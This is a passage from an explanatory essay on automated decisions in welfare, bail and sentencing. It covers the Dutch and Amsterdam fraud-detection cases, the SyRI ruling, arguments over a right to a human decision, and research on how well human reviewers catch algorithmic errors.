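*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared defendants for whom the law recommended no money bail with high-risk defendants, for whom it made no recommendation. The recommendation made white defendants 17.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, but Black defendants only 9.4 points more likely. Overall, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, there would still have been a gap of 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

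Most of the racial difference came from judges in counties with many Black defendants, who changed their decisions less for everyone, so it does not show that individual judges favoured white defendants. Once Albright allowed for differences between judges, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Discretion can therefore increase inequality across a state even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Both groups gained from the recommendation, so someone who cares only about how many people avoid money bail might still welcome it.

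The racial figures are less certain than the finding that recommendations change decisions. A later version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) leaves out the analysis by race. It also corrects for the likelihood that some judges ignored the risk categories before the law, and estimates the effect for defendants near the cut-off at 30–40%, down from 50% in the earlier version.

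Human discretion can lead to unfair decisions, but it can also protect people from harm by an automated tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Virginia judges who received risk scores at sentencing gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. It also reports that following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and that judges prevented some of this harm by often departing from it.

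The value of individual attention seems to depend on who gives it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large US city who could override a bail algorithm. They compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that lenient judges did not look worse merely for being lenient. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points.

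The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent offence. The study included only 62 judges, so its findings about the best ones are based on a handful of people. Still, most of the judges decided worse than the algorithm despite having more information, which makes it hard to defend discretion simply on the grounds that human judges can see the whole person.

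Giving judges a risk score may also change very little. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received the Public Safety Assessment agreed with it about 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges made about as many mistakes as judges who did not receive it, and that the result was similar across race and gender.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

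Welfare fraud systems have produced some of the clearest examples of errors that harm some groups more than others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits. When the practice came to light in 2019, the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, some became poor, and the government resigned in 2021.

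The total does not show how many accusations came from the profiles and how many from officials' own suspicions, since people had to act on what the algorithm produced. But random mistakes would not have fallen mainly on migrant families, so the scandal involved unfairness between groups as well as many errors.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a system called Smart Check to avoid such failures. At the time, caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home without warning. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to do the first screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

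Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, which had two drawbacks. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the model could learn their biases. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

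The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained Amsterdam's welfare fraud model. Its technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, shows how much the first version's apparent fairness depended on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
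| Share of applicants in order who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were in order | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag against them was more often wrong. Based on the figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. This difference makes the measures disagree. It might reflect real differences in the applications, caseworkers' past suspicions, or both.

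Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. This was reasonable, but if a smaller proportion of one group's applications are in order, the same share of wrong flags falls on fewer people, and each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

The developers then tried to correct the bias by changing how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. In tests, the two groups then had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the model became less fair to parents, and the gap in the reliability of its flags grew.

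The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision. So a wrong flag could lead to an investigation but could not by itself cause anyone to lose their benefit.

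The model flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The threshold was probably too low, given how many suspicious cases the training data contained, but this does not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may explain part of the change, since 1,600 applications is a small number once divided into groups. Accounts of the comparison with caseworkers differ. Pulitzer Center reports that staff reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had replaced their screening entirely.

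In November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for a consultancy.

Smart Check also raised procedural doubts that better statistics would not have settled. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but then asked it to abandon the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told elected council members about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. A right of appeal might not have gained recipients' trust. In research that the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises, a hypothetical right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly.

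Abandoning the system didn't make the process fair. During development, the city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It went back to their judgement anyway. Loek Berkers, one of the developers, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. The city had good reason to stop a model that performed no better than its staff, and equally good reason to correct how they chose whom to investigate.

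### One error in every case

Even if a system and a group of officials make the same number of mistakes on average, the mistakes are distributed differently. Suppose that 30,000 claimants in the example pipeline have an employer whose name appears in two spellings. The agency divides their claims equally among 100 caseworkers, each of whom independently has a 5% chance of habitually counting the two spellings as two jobs. On average, five caseworkers will do this and wrongly flag 1,500 people. If one script handles all the claims and has the same 5% chance of containing this fault, the average is still 1,500, but the actual number will be either zero or 30,000. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is about 650 claimants with the caseworkers and about 6,500 with the script.

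Differences between officials also help people notice mistakes. A supervisor can see that five caseworkers flag far more of these claims than their colleagues. A claimant who asks for a second opinion will probably get an official without the habit, but running the script again produces the same answer. Other agencies that reuse the script's output repeat the mistake. Consistency then harms claimants, because the script treats everyone with two spellings wrongly in the same way and no case stands out.

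Errors on this scale have happened. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud while using an algorithm, as the Pulitzer Center notes, and Robodebt applied one faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. But real caseworkers are less independent than those in the example. They follow the same manual, learn from the same colleagues and may share a prejudice, as the Dutch student-grant officers did.

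A shared fault in software is also easier to repair. An engineer can correct the script once, and the agency can search its records for everyone affected, whereas changing the habits of 100 people takes longer and may not work. This helps little unless somebody looks for the fault. Amsterdam found the bias in its first model by testing for it before using the model on anyone. Rotterdam used a similar system on its residents and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run such a test. It suspended the system after journalists found that it was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

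## Which human rights depend on a human decision

People flagged by Rotterdam's biased system could object only to its bias, which a fairer formula would fix without handing the decision to an official. Other people object to having any formula judge them. Floridi and Taddeo's worry about human rights could refer to either objection. If people have a right to a human decision, an agency violates it whenever software decides alone, however accurate the software is. If they have only rights that human decisions have usually protected, the agency can automate as long as it protects those rights in another way.

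In *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, Langford describes human rights specialists' reaction to automated public decisions as mixed and, on balance, negative. Optimists expect more predictable decisions and wider access to legal services, while critics fear arbitrariness, inequality and new forms of social control.

### What a caseworker protected

Five rights are most often at stake when an agency automates decisions about benefits.

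| Right | What a caseworker contributed | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Could say why a claim looked wrong | Software that lists the entries behind a flag, if the formula is simple enough |
| A hearing | Listened to the claimant's account | A person who hears the claimant after the system has flagged the claim |
| Privacy | Had time to look only at records that seemed relevant | Legal limits on which databases the agency may link |
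| Non-discrimination | Sometimes noticed unfair treatment, and sometimes caused it | Regular tests of error rates in each group |
| An effective remedy | Could correct a mistake or take it to a superior | A complaints office or tribunal with power to change the result |

The right to a hearing is the hardest to satisfy without a human being. American due process law generally requires notice and some kind of hearing before the state takes something from a person. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds it hard to make sense of a hearing unless a person either listens to the arguments or reads them. But that person need not make the first decision. Huq suggests that claims about a right to a human decision are about when people take part, not whether they do. If the cleaner in the example pipeline can show her payslips to an official before the agency stops her benefit, she has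 had a hearing even though software opened the case. If the hearing comes only after six months without money, it does little to protect her.

Some laws seem to require a human decision. A defendant in an American criminal trial can insist on a jury, and Huq reasons that if a judge may not take the jurors' place, a machine may not either. In 1978, France prohibited courts from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on automatic processing that described their personality or profile, and applied the same rule to administrative decisions. A 1995 EU directive contained a similar right, which continues in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

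Huq found that the French law and the directive had little practical effect, and found little record of why lawmakers had wanted the directive's rule. One legal scholar explained the rule by pointing to automation's potential to reduce people's role in important decisions. Huq objects that this only restates the rule. The same objection applies to Floridi and Taddeo's sentence about reducing human involvement, unless someone can explain why a human decision is valuable in itself.

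### The dignity argument

The usual explanation appeals to dignity. It can be set out as follows:

1. When the state makes a serious decision about someone, it must treat them as a person.
2. Treating someone as a person includes trying to understand their situation.
3. A machine cannot understand anyone's situation.
4. So if the state leaves a serious decision to a machine, it fails to treat the person concerned as a person.
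5. People therefore have a right to a human decision in serious matters.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) come close to this view in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They also argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. In the example pipeline, an investigator might ask whether the cleaner hid any income, while the formula calculates how similar her record is to those of people who were overpaid.

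The premise that machines cannot understand is easy to accept for a scoring formula, but less certain for a language model that reads the cleaner's letter, asks her about the two employers and revises its assessment. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be understanding. Someone who thinks it would not be could argue that judging another person's hardship requires knowing what hardship is like, but many human officials do not know that either.

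The second premise is harder to defend when the machine decides correctly. If the pipeline approves a claim within an hour and pays the right amount, it is hard to see how the agency has insulted the claimant, even though nobody tried to understand her. A defender of the argument could limit it to unfavourable decisions. Suppose the system correctly finds that a man was overpaid. He accepts the figure but wants to explain that he reported his income late because his mother was dying. If the law requires everyone to repay, a caseworker could sympathise but could not change the result, but if officials can waive debts for hardship, he has lost a chance to persuade one of them. The argument is therefore much stronger where the law gives officials discretion.

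A careless human decision is a harder problem for the argument. A caseworker who confirms a flag after ten seconds could understand the claimant but has not tried to, and so, by the second premise, also fails to treat her as a person. If the argument works, it supports a right to a decision by a human who pays attention. A defender might reply that a careless official, unlike a formula, can wrong the claimant and owe her an apology. That difference is real, but it is a strange reason to prefer the careless official.

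Having people read claims also costs money, though perhaps less than agencies suppose. As an illustration, if each claim took ten minutes, reading all one million would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time staff for a year. Reading only 20,000 flagged claims would take two staff. The cost is therefore a weak objection to having a person read a claim before the agency accuses anyone, though it is a serious objection to a right to a human decision on every claim.

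Some claimants would prefer an automated decision. A woman in a small town may not want a neighbour at the welfare office to read about her divorce, and someone whom officials have disbelieved before may trust a formula more. It would be odd to override their choice to protect their dignity, since respecting people usually includes respecting their choices. The law could let people waive the right to a human decision. But if a human decision takes three months and an automated one takes a week, a claimant with no savings has little real choice.

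A preference for human judgement can also lead to worse results. Huq describes how the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018, under pressure from residents. Human decision-makers then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The tool assessed pipes rather than people, so the example does not refute the dignity argument, but it shows that people may want a human to decide even when no one's dignity is involved and the result is worse for them.

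*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a way to keep part of the argument without requiring a human decision every time. It starts from the premise that every rule has exceptions, and proposes three considerations for deciding whether a data-driven rule respects them: individualization, uncertainty and harm. For the pipeline, this would mean asking whether the formula accounts for what is unusual about the cleaner's work, how confident anyone can be in her score, and how much a mistake would hurt her. An agency could let software approve ordinary claims and require a person to review a claim when the score is uncertain and the claimant could lose her rent money. But a wrong score may appear certain, for example when the name-matching script treats one job as two, and that rule would not send it to a person.

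### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. He discusses only state decisions that give individuals benefits or coerce them, and thinks machines are a realistic option only where there are many similar decisions and enough past data to make useful predictions. Such decisions include welfare, bail and sentencing, but not most trials.

Huq considers four possible justifications for the right. Human decisions might be more accurate overall. The people affected might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons. Machine decisions might be objectionable in themselves because they are not properly reasoned or do not treat people as individuals. Or automation might harm society more widely, for example by changing who holds power. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right. One reason is that human and machine decisions are less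 distinct than they first appear, because people design the machines and choose how to use them. In the example pipeline, the manager who sets the threshold has already made part of the decision about every claimant.

Huq would rule out machine decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict, as when an employer has no good measure of job performance, and where a decision calls for ethical judgement. The second exception would give the man who reported his income late much of what the dignity argument would give him, because whether his hardship deserves mercy is a moral question.

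For the remaining decisions, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a score is calibrated if it matches what happens. For example, about 80% of the claimants given an 80% chance of having been overpaid should turn out to have been overpaid. If only half were, everyone with that score would have the same complaint. Huq's right also includes due process, privacy and equality. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he argues that there is no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to correct, and that a right to a human decision might block useful improvements.

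Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* adds that individual appeals can make a system less accurate. For example, if mostly wealthy parents challenge low but correct grades from an automated school grading system, human reviewers may mistakenly raise some of those grades. The article therefore recommends reviewing the whole system's performance as well as individual cases.

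Whether this happens depends on who appeals. Suppose, for illustration, that a system flags 1,000 people, 300 of them wrongly. If 100 wrongly flagged people and 100 correctly flagged people appeal, and reviewers cancel 90% of the wrong flags they review and 20% of the correct ones, errors fall from 300 to 230. If only 10 wrongly flagged people appeal, along with 100 correctly flagged people, errors rise to 311. This is a good reason to worry about systems in which few people object, as in the Robodebt pilots. But this calculation gives equal weight to both kinds of error, and many people think it is worse to accuse someone who did nothing wrong than to miss an overpayment.

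Calibration alone also does little for the cleaner. If a perfectly calibrated system flags people with a 70% chance of having been overpaid, it will still be wrong about three in ten of them. She needs someone to correct her record, however accurate the system is on average. Huq can reply that his right includes due process, but due process would give her at least some chance to be heard.

Huq illustrates the fear of automation with the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check confused her record. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, from whose book Huq takes the story, credits one conscientious person with finding the mistake. The case supports Huq because a better system would not have flagged Taylor, but it also supports his opponents because the system did not find its own error. Solove and Matsumi would dispute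 that machines are better just because people are so flawed. They also accept that people often review an algorithm's output badly, so their position does not imply that adding a reviewer would be enough.

### How a remedy can fail

The right to an effective remedy allows people whose rights have been violated to take the matter to an authority that can correct it. Automation can make this right useless even when the law still guarantees it. The claimant may not know that an automated system was involved, may be unable to find out why it flagged her, or may find nobody with the power to change the result.

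Suppose the cleaner's letter mentions "a discrepancy in your income" but not the pipeline. She has no reason to ask how software matched her employers' names, so she looks for a mistake of her own. If she learns about the system and asks for an explanation, the agency may send her a general description of it. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, points out that such a description may not help people understand what happened in their own case. Even if she works out that the script counted one job twice, the clerk who answers the phone may be unable to change her record.

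The agency can avoid these failures without having a person decide every claim. It can automatically tell claimants that it used a system and, in simple cases, list the entries that raised their scores. But a person must be able to overrule the system when a claimant produces evidence that it did not consider. The right to a remedy therefore supports human involvement after a contested decision more strongly than before every decision.

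### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court considered several of these problems in a case about SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), a legal instrument that the government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI was separate from the childcare benefits system that led to the government's resignation in 2021. A coalition including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the campaign group Privacy First sued the state, and the Netherlands Trade Union Confederation joined the case.

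SyRI linked records from different public bodies. These bodies asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project, usually in a particular neighbourhood, and could supply 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing and integration into Dutch society. A processing agency replaced names with codes and combined the files. A risk model then gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. One sign might be two people receiving benefits who had registered at different addresses but seemed to live together. Analysts at the labour inspectorate decoded the records of people who scored above a cut-off and checked for false positives and negatives. If a person still seemed worth investigating, the minister sent the participating bodies a risk report. The state could keep the report for up to two years, and police and prosecutors could also ask for it.

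In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). A state may interfere with this right under a law that pursues a legitimate aim, if the interference is necessary and proportionate. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, and it did not object to risk profiles in general. It ruled against the state because the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the invasion of private life.

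Secrecy was the main problem. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the court could not check the state's claim that SyRI was only a simple decision tree. The law did not require the government to tell people that it had processed their data or issued a risk report about them. People could ask to check a register, but they had little reason to ask unless they already suspected they were in it. The court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against such a report.

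Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court did not think this was necessarily unlawful, but it saw a risk that the system would link fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and it could not check whether the safeguards prevented this. The court also found it hard to imagine a type of personal data that SyRI could not use, and criticised the lack of an independent review before each project. The committee that advised on projects consisted of bodies with an interest in fighting fraud, and its advice was not binding.

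The state could point to analysts who checked the computer's selections and officials who had to investigate before anyone lost a benefit. The court held that the analysts' check was not a sufficient safeguard because the public could not know how they made the final selection. It also held that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed. An agency therefore cannot assume that flagging someone is harmless just because a person makes the final decision.

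The SyRI judgment does not establish a right to a human decision. The court declined to decide whether SyRI made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, or whether it violated the Convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. The court relied on the right to private life to protect people's ability to discover and challenge what the state had done. Because the ruling rested on a combination of circumstances, a system that used less data and published its indicators might be lawful. The court declared that the SyRI provisions did not bind the successful claimants and the people whose interests they represented, but it did not order the state to publish the risk models or destroy the data.

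### The UK Joint Committee's report

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached similar conclusions about secrecy and remedies in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report, published on 14 September, followed an inquiry that began in July 2025 and received more than 70 written submissions. The committee concluded that people often do not know that AI is affecting them, that it is often unclear why a system produced a result, and that gaps between regulators leave some people without redress. Its examples include systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

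The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), says the right to an effective remedy is endangered because people know too little about how organisations use AI in decisions and lack effective ways to challenge the results. It also states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. Crick explains that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission, practical power and enough time to act on that view. These conditions matter for remedies because an investigator may see that the cleaner's flag is wrong and still be unable to remove it.

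The committee's main proposal is a dedicated AI Bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. Organisations would have to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and what they use it for. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them, and some uses would be illegal. Both developers and the organisations that buy their systems would have to take steps to prevent harm, because the committee thinks powerful developers can too easily pass liability to their customers. The committee also wants stronger data protection rules on automated decisions, and a single independent oversight body that could receive concerns and penalise organisations.

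These proposals would only partly solve the cleaner's problems. If the system had to be disclosed, she would know what to ask about, and a single oversight body would give her somewhere to go. But an explanation of the system's purpose might not show her why it flagged her. The body would also need the power to have her result changed, or she could win her complaint and still owe the money.

The committee also wants the Bill to implement in full the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, including enough information for people to contest decisions. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* that the UK has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The treaty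 therefore does not yet bind the country.

The committee can recommend legislation but cannot require it. In July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a dedicated AI Bill. The government had two months to answer the committee's report. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, it made no commitments by the deadline, and the organisation joined other groups and experts in writing to the prime minister to urge a change of course.

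## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The usual remedy for errors in automated decisions is to have a person check the output before it takes effect. If reviewers reliably caught wrong flags, a welfare agency could use fast software and still protect claimants like the cleaner. Researchers have tested how well doctors, judges, recruiters and paid volunteers catch such errors. The results are mostly discouraging, but more mixed than critics of human oversight suggest.

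### Green's survey of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight, and found three kinds of rule among them. He uses "oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement about a particular output, such as a judge's decision to follow or ignore a risk score.

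| Kind of rule | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can escape the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
| Stresses that officials keep their discretion | 14 | Developers of American risk scores tell courts that judges may override them | People tend to override good advice and follow bad advice |
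| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do little good |

Documents that ask for meaningful input generally expect reviewers to be free to override the system, to understand it and to weigh all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that any of this works. Judges can already override risk scores, and most of them do so badly. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Training reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it. Police in London using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

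Green also argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is only useful if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough for that purpose. Green thinks that if officials must constantly correct an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

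He also complains that the rules shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were careless, but they also took the blame for a system they had not chosen, a position Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Green supports his claim about reviewers' performance with a large body of experiments. His claims about legitimacy and blame depend on a few cases, which can't show how often agencies use reviewers as cover. He also cites a contrary study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes. He proposes relying on institutions, which would have to justify a system publicly before using it. Wilson and colleagues, who build on his work, use "humanwashing"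 to mean mentioning a human in the loop to reassure people without showing that the human has any effect.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. It can cause commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the system gave no alert. An investigator who approves the flag on the cleaner without opening her payslips makes a commission error.

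*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made the system's suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still got most cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions.

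Some of this may be ordinary deference to advice. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and others, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label. A welfare agency might therefore see the same effect if it replaced the score with a colleague's note saying "looks suspicious".

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. The group given the mistakes had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores.

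Other studies find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the effect depends on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An investigator in a welfare office has more expertise than an online worker and more reason to care, but also has more files to review.

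### Anchoring on the first answer

A reviewer can check a case conscientiously and still end up too close to the system's answer because she relies too heavily on the first estimate she sees. Psychologists call this anchoring. Suppose an investigator who read the cleaner's file without seeing the system's score would put the chance of an overpayment at 30%. If the screen shows a score of 80%, she may read the same short contracts and changes of address as signs of concealment, and settle on 55%. She has checked the evidence herself, which a reviewer showing automation bias would not do, but the score has influenced how she interprets it.

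People also anchor on their own first answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, AI advice improved performance overall, and automation bias in its purest form appeared in only about 7% of cases. But the pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their initial assessments. Asking reviewers to judge a case before seeing the AI's advice may therefore protect them from bad advice but also lead them to reject some good advice.

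### Rare errors

People find it hard to keep noticing something that seldom happens. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and have observed it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they had practised the task and knew the proportion.

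Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of recognising a rare case, a majority vote will catch about 35% of such cases. A majority vote does worse than a single reviewer whenever each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. Epping and colleagues found this pattern in the students' answers at 10% prevalence. An agency could instead let any one of the three reviewers flag a case, which would catch 78% of the rare cases, but it would pay for three reviews and get more false alarms.

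In the example pipeline, about 86% of the 57,500 flags are wrong, so real overpayments are the rare cases in the investigators' queue. If the prevalence effect carries over from images to case files, it would lead investigators to clear some people who really were overpaid, while automation bias would push them to confirm flags. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be stronger. The prevalence effect is a clearer problem for an auditor who samples the claims the system did not flag, because only about one in 470 of them contains an error. It also becomes a greater problem for investigators as the system improves, because a better formula makes wrong flags harder to find among the right ones.

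### Effort and time pressure

Disagreeing with a system usually takes more work than agreeing with it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra work in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they reported. A performance bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than people who liked automation.

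Offices often create the same incentive without meaning to. If an investigator can confirm a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to cancel it, the form encourages wrong accusations. Requiring a written reason for both choices would remove the difference in effort, but it would slow reviews down.

The evidence on time pressure is weak. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it may have led pathologists to move further towards the wrong answer when the bias occurred. The experiment contained few cases of automation bias, so it could easily have missed an effect on frequency. Mild time stress in an experiment is also very different from working in an office with a backlog of several months, or approving an AI agent's actions one after another all day.

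### Loss of skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". The central one, as Green recounts it, is that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operators, then ask the same operators to check that the machine is doing it properly. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. The operators also get less practice at the task, like the Air France pilots who had seldom flown by hand at high altitude.

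The best-known recent evidence for this worry comes from a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study, which took place at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool to mark possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the tool was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate in examinations done without the tool fell to 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

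A fall of six percentage points among such experienced doctors is alarming, but the study was not randomised. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since reported a more reassuring result in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of a similar tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the tool and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the tool and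 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after using the tool differed significantly from its rate before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Given the margins of error, a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely among these doctors, but a smaller one is possible.

Skill loss is therefore plausible but unproven for experienced people over a few months. Neither study covers the effects over ten years in an office where new investigators have never judged a claim without a score. Those investigators would have no earlier skill to lose, and the agency would have nobody to compare them with.

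### Overseers and discriminatory advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct a system that discriminates. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

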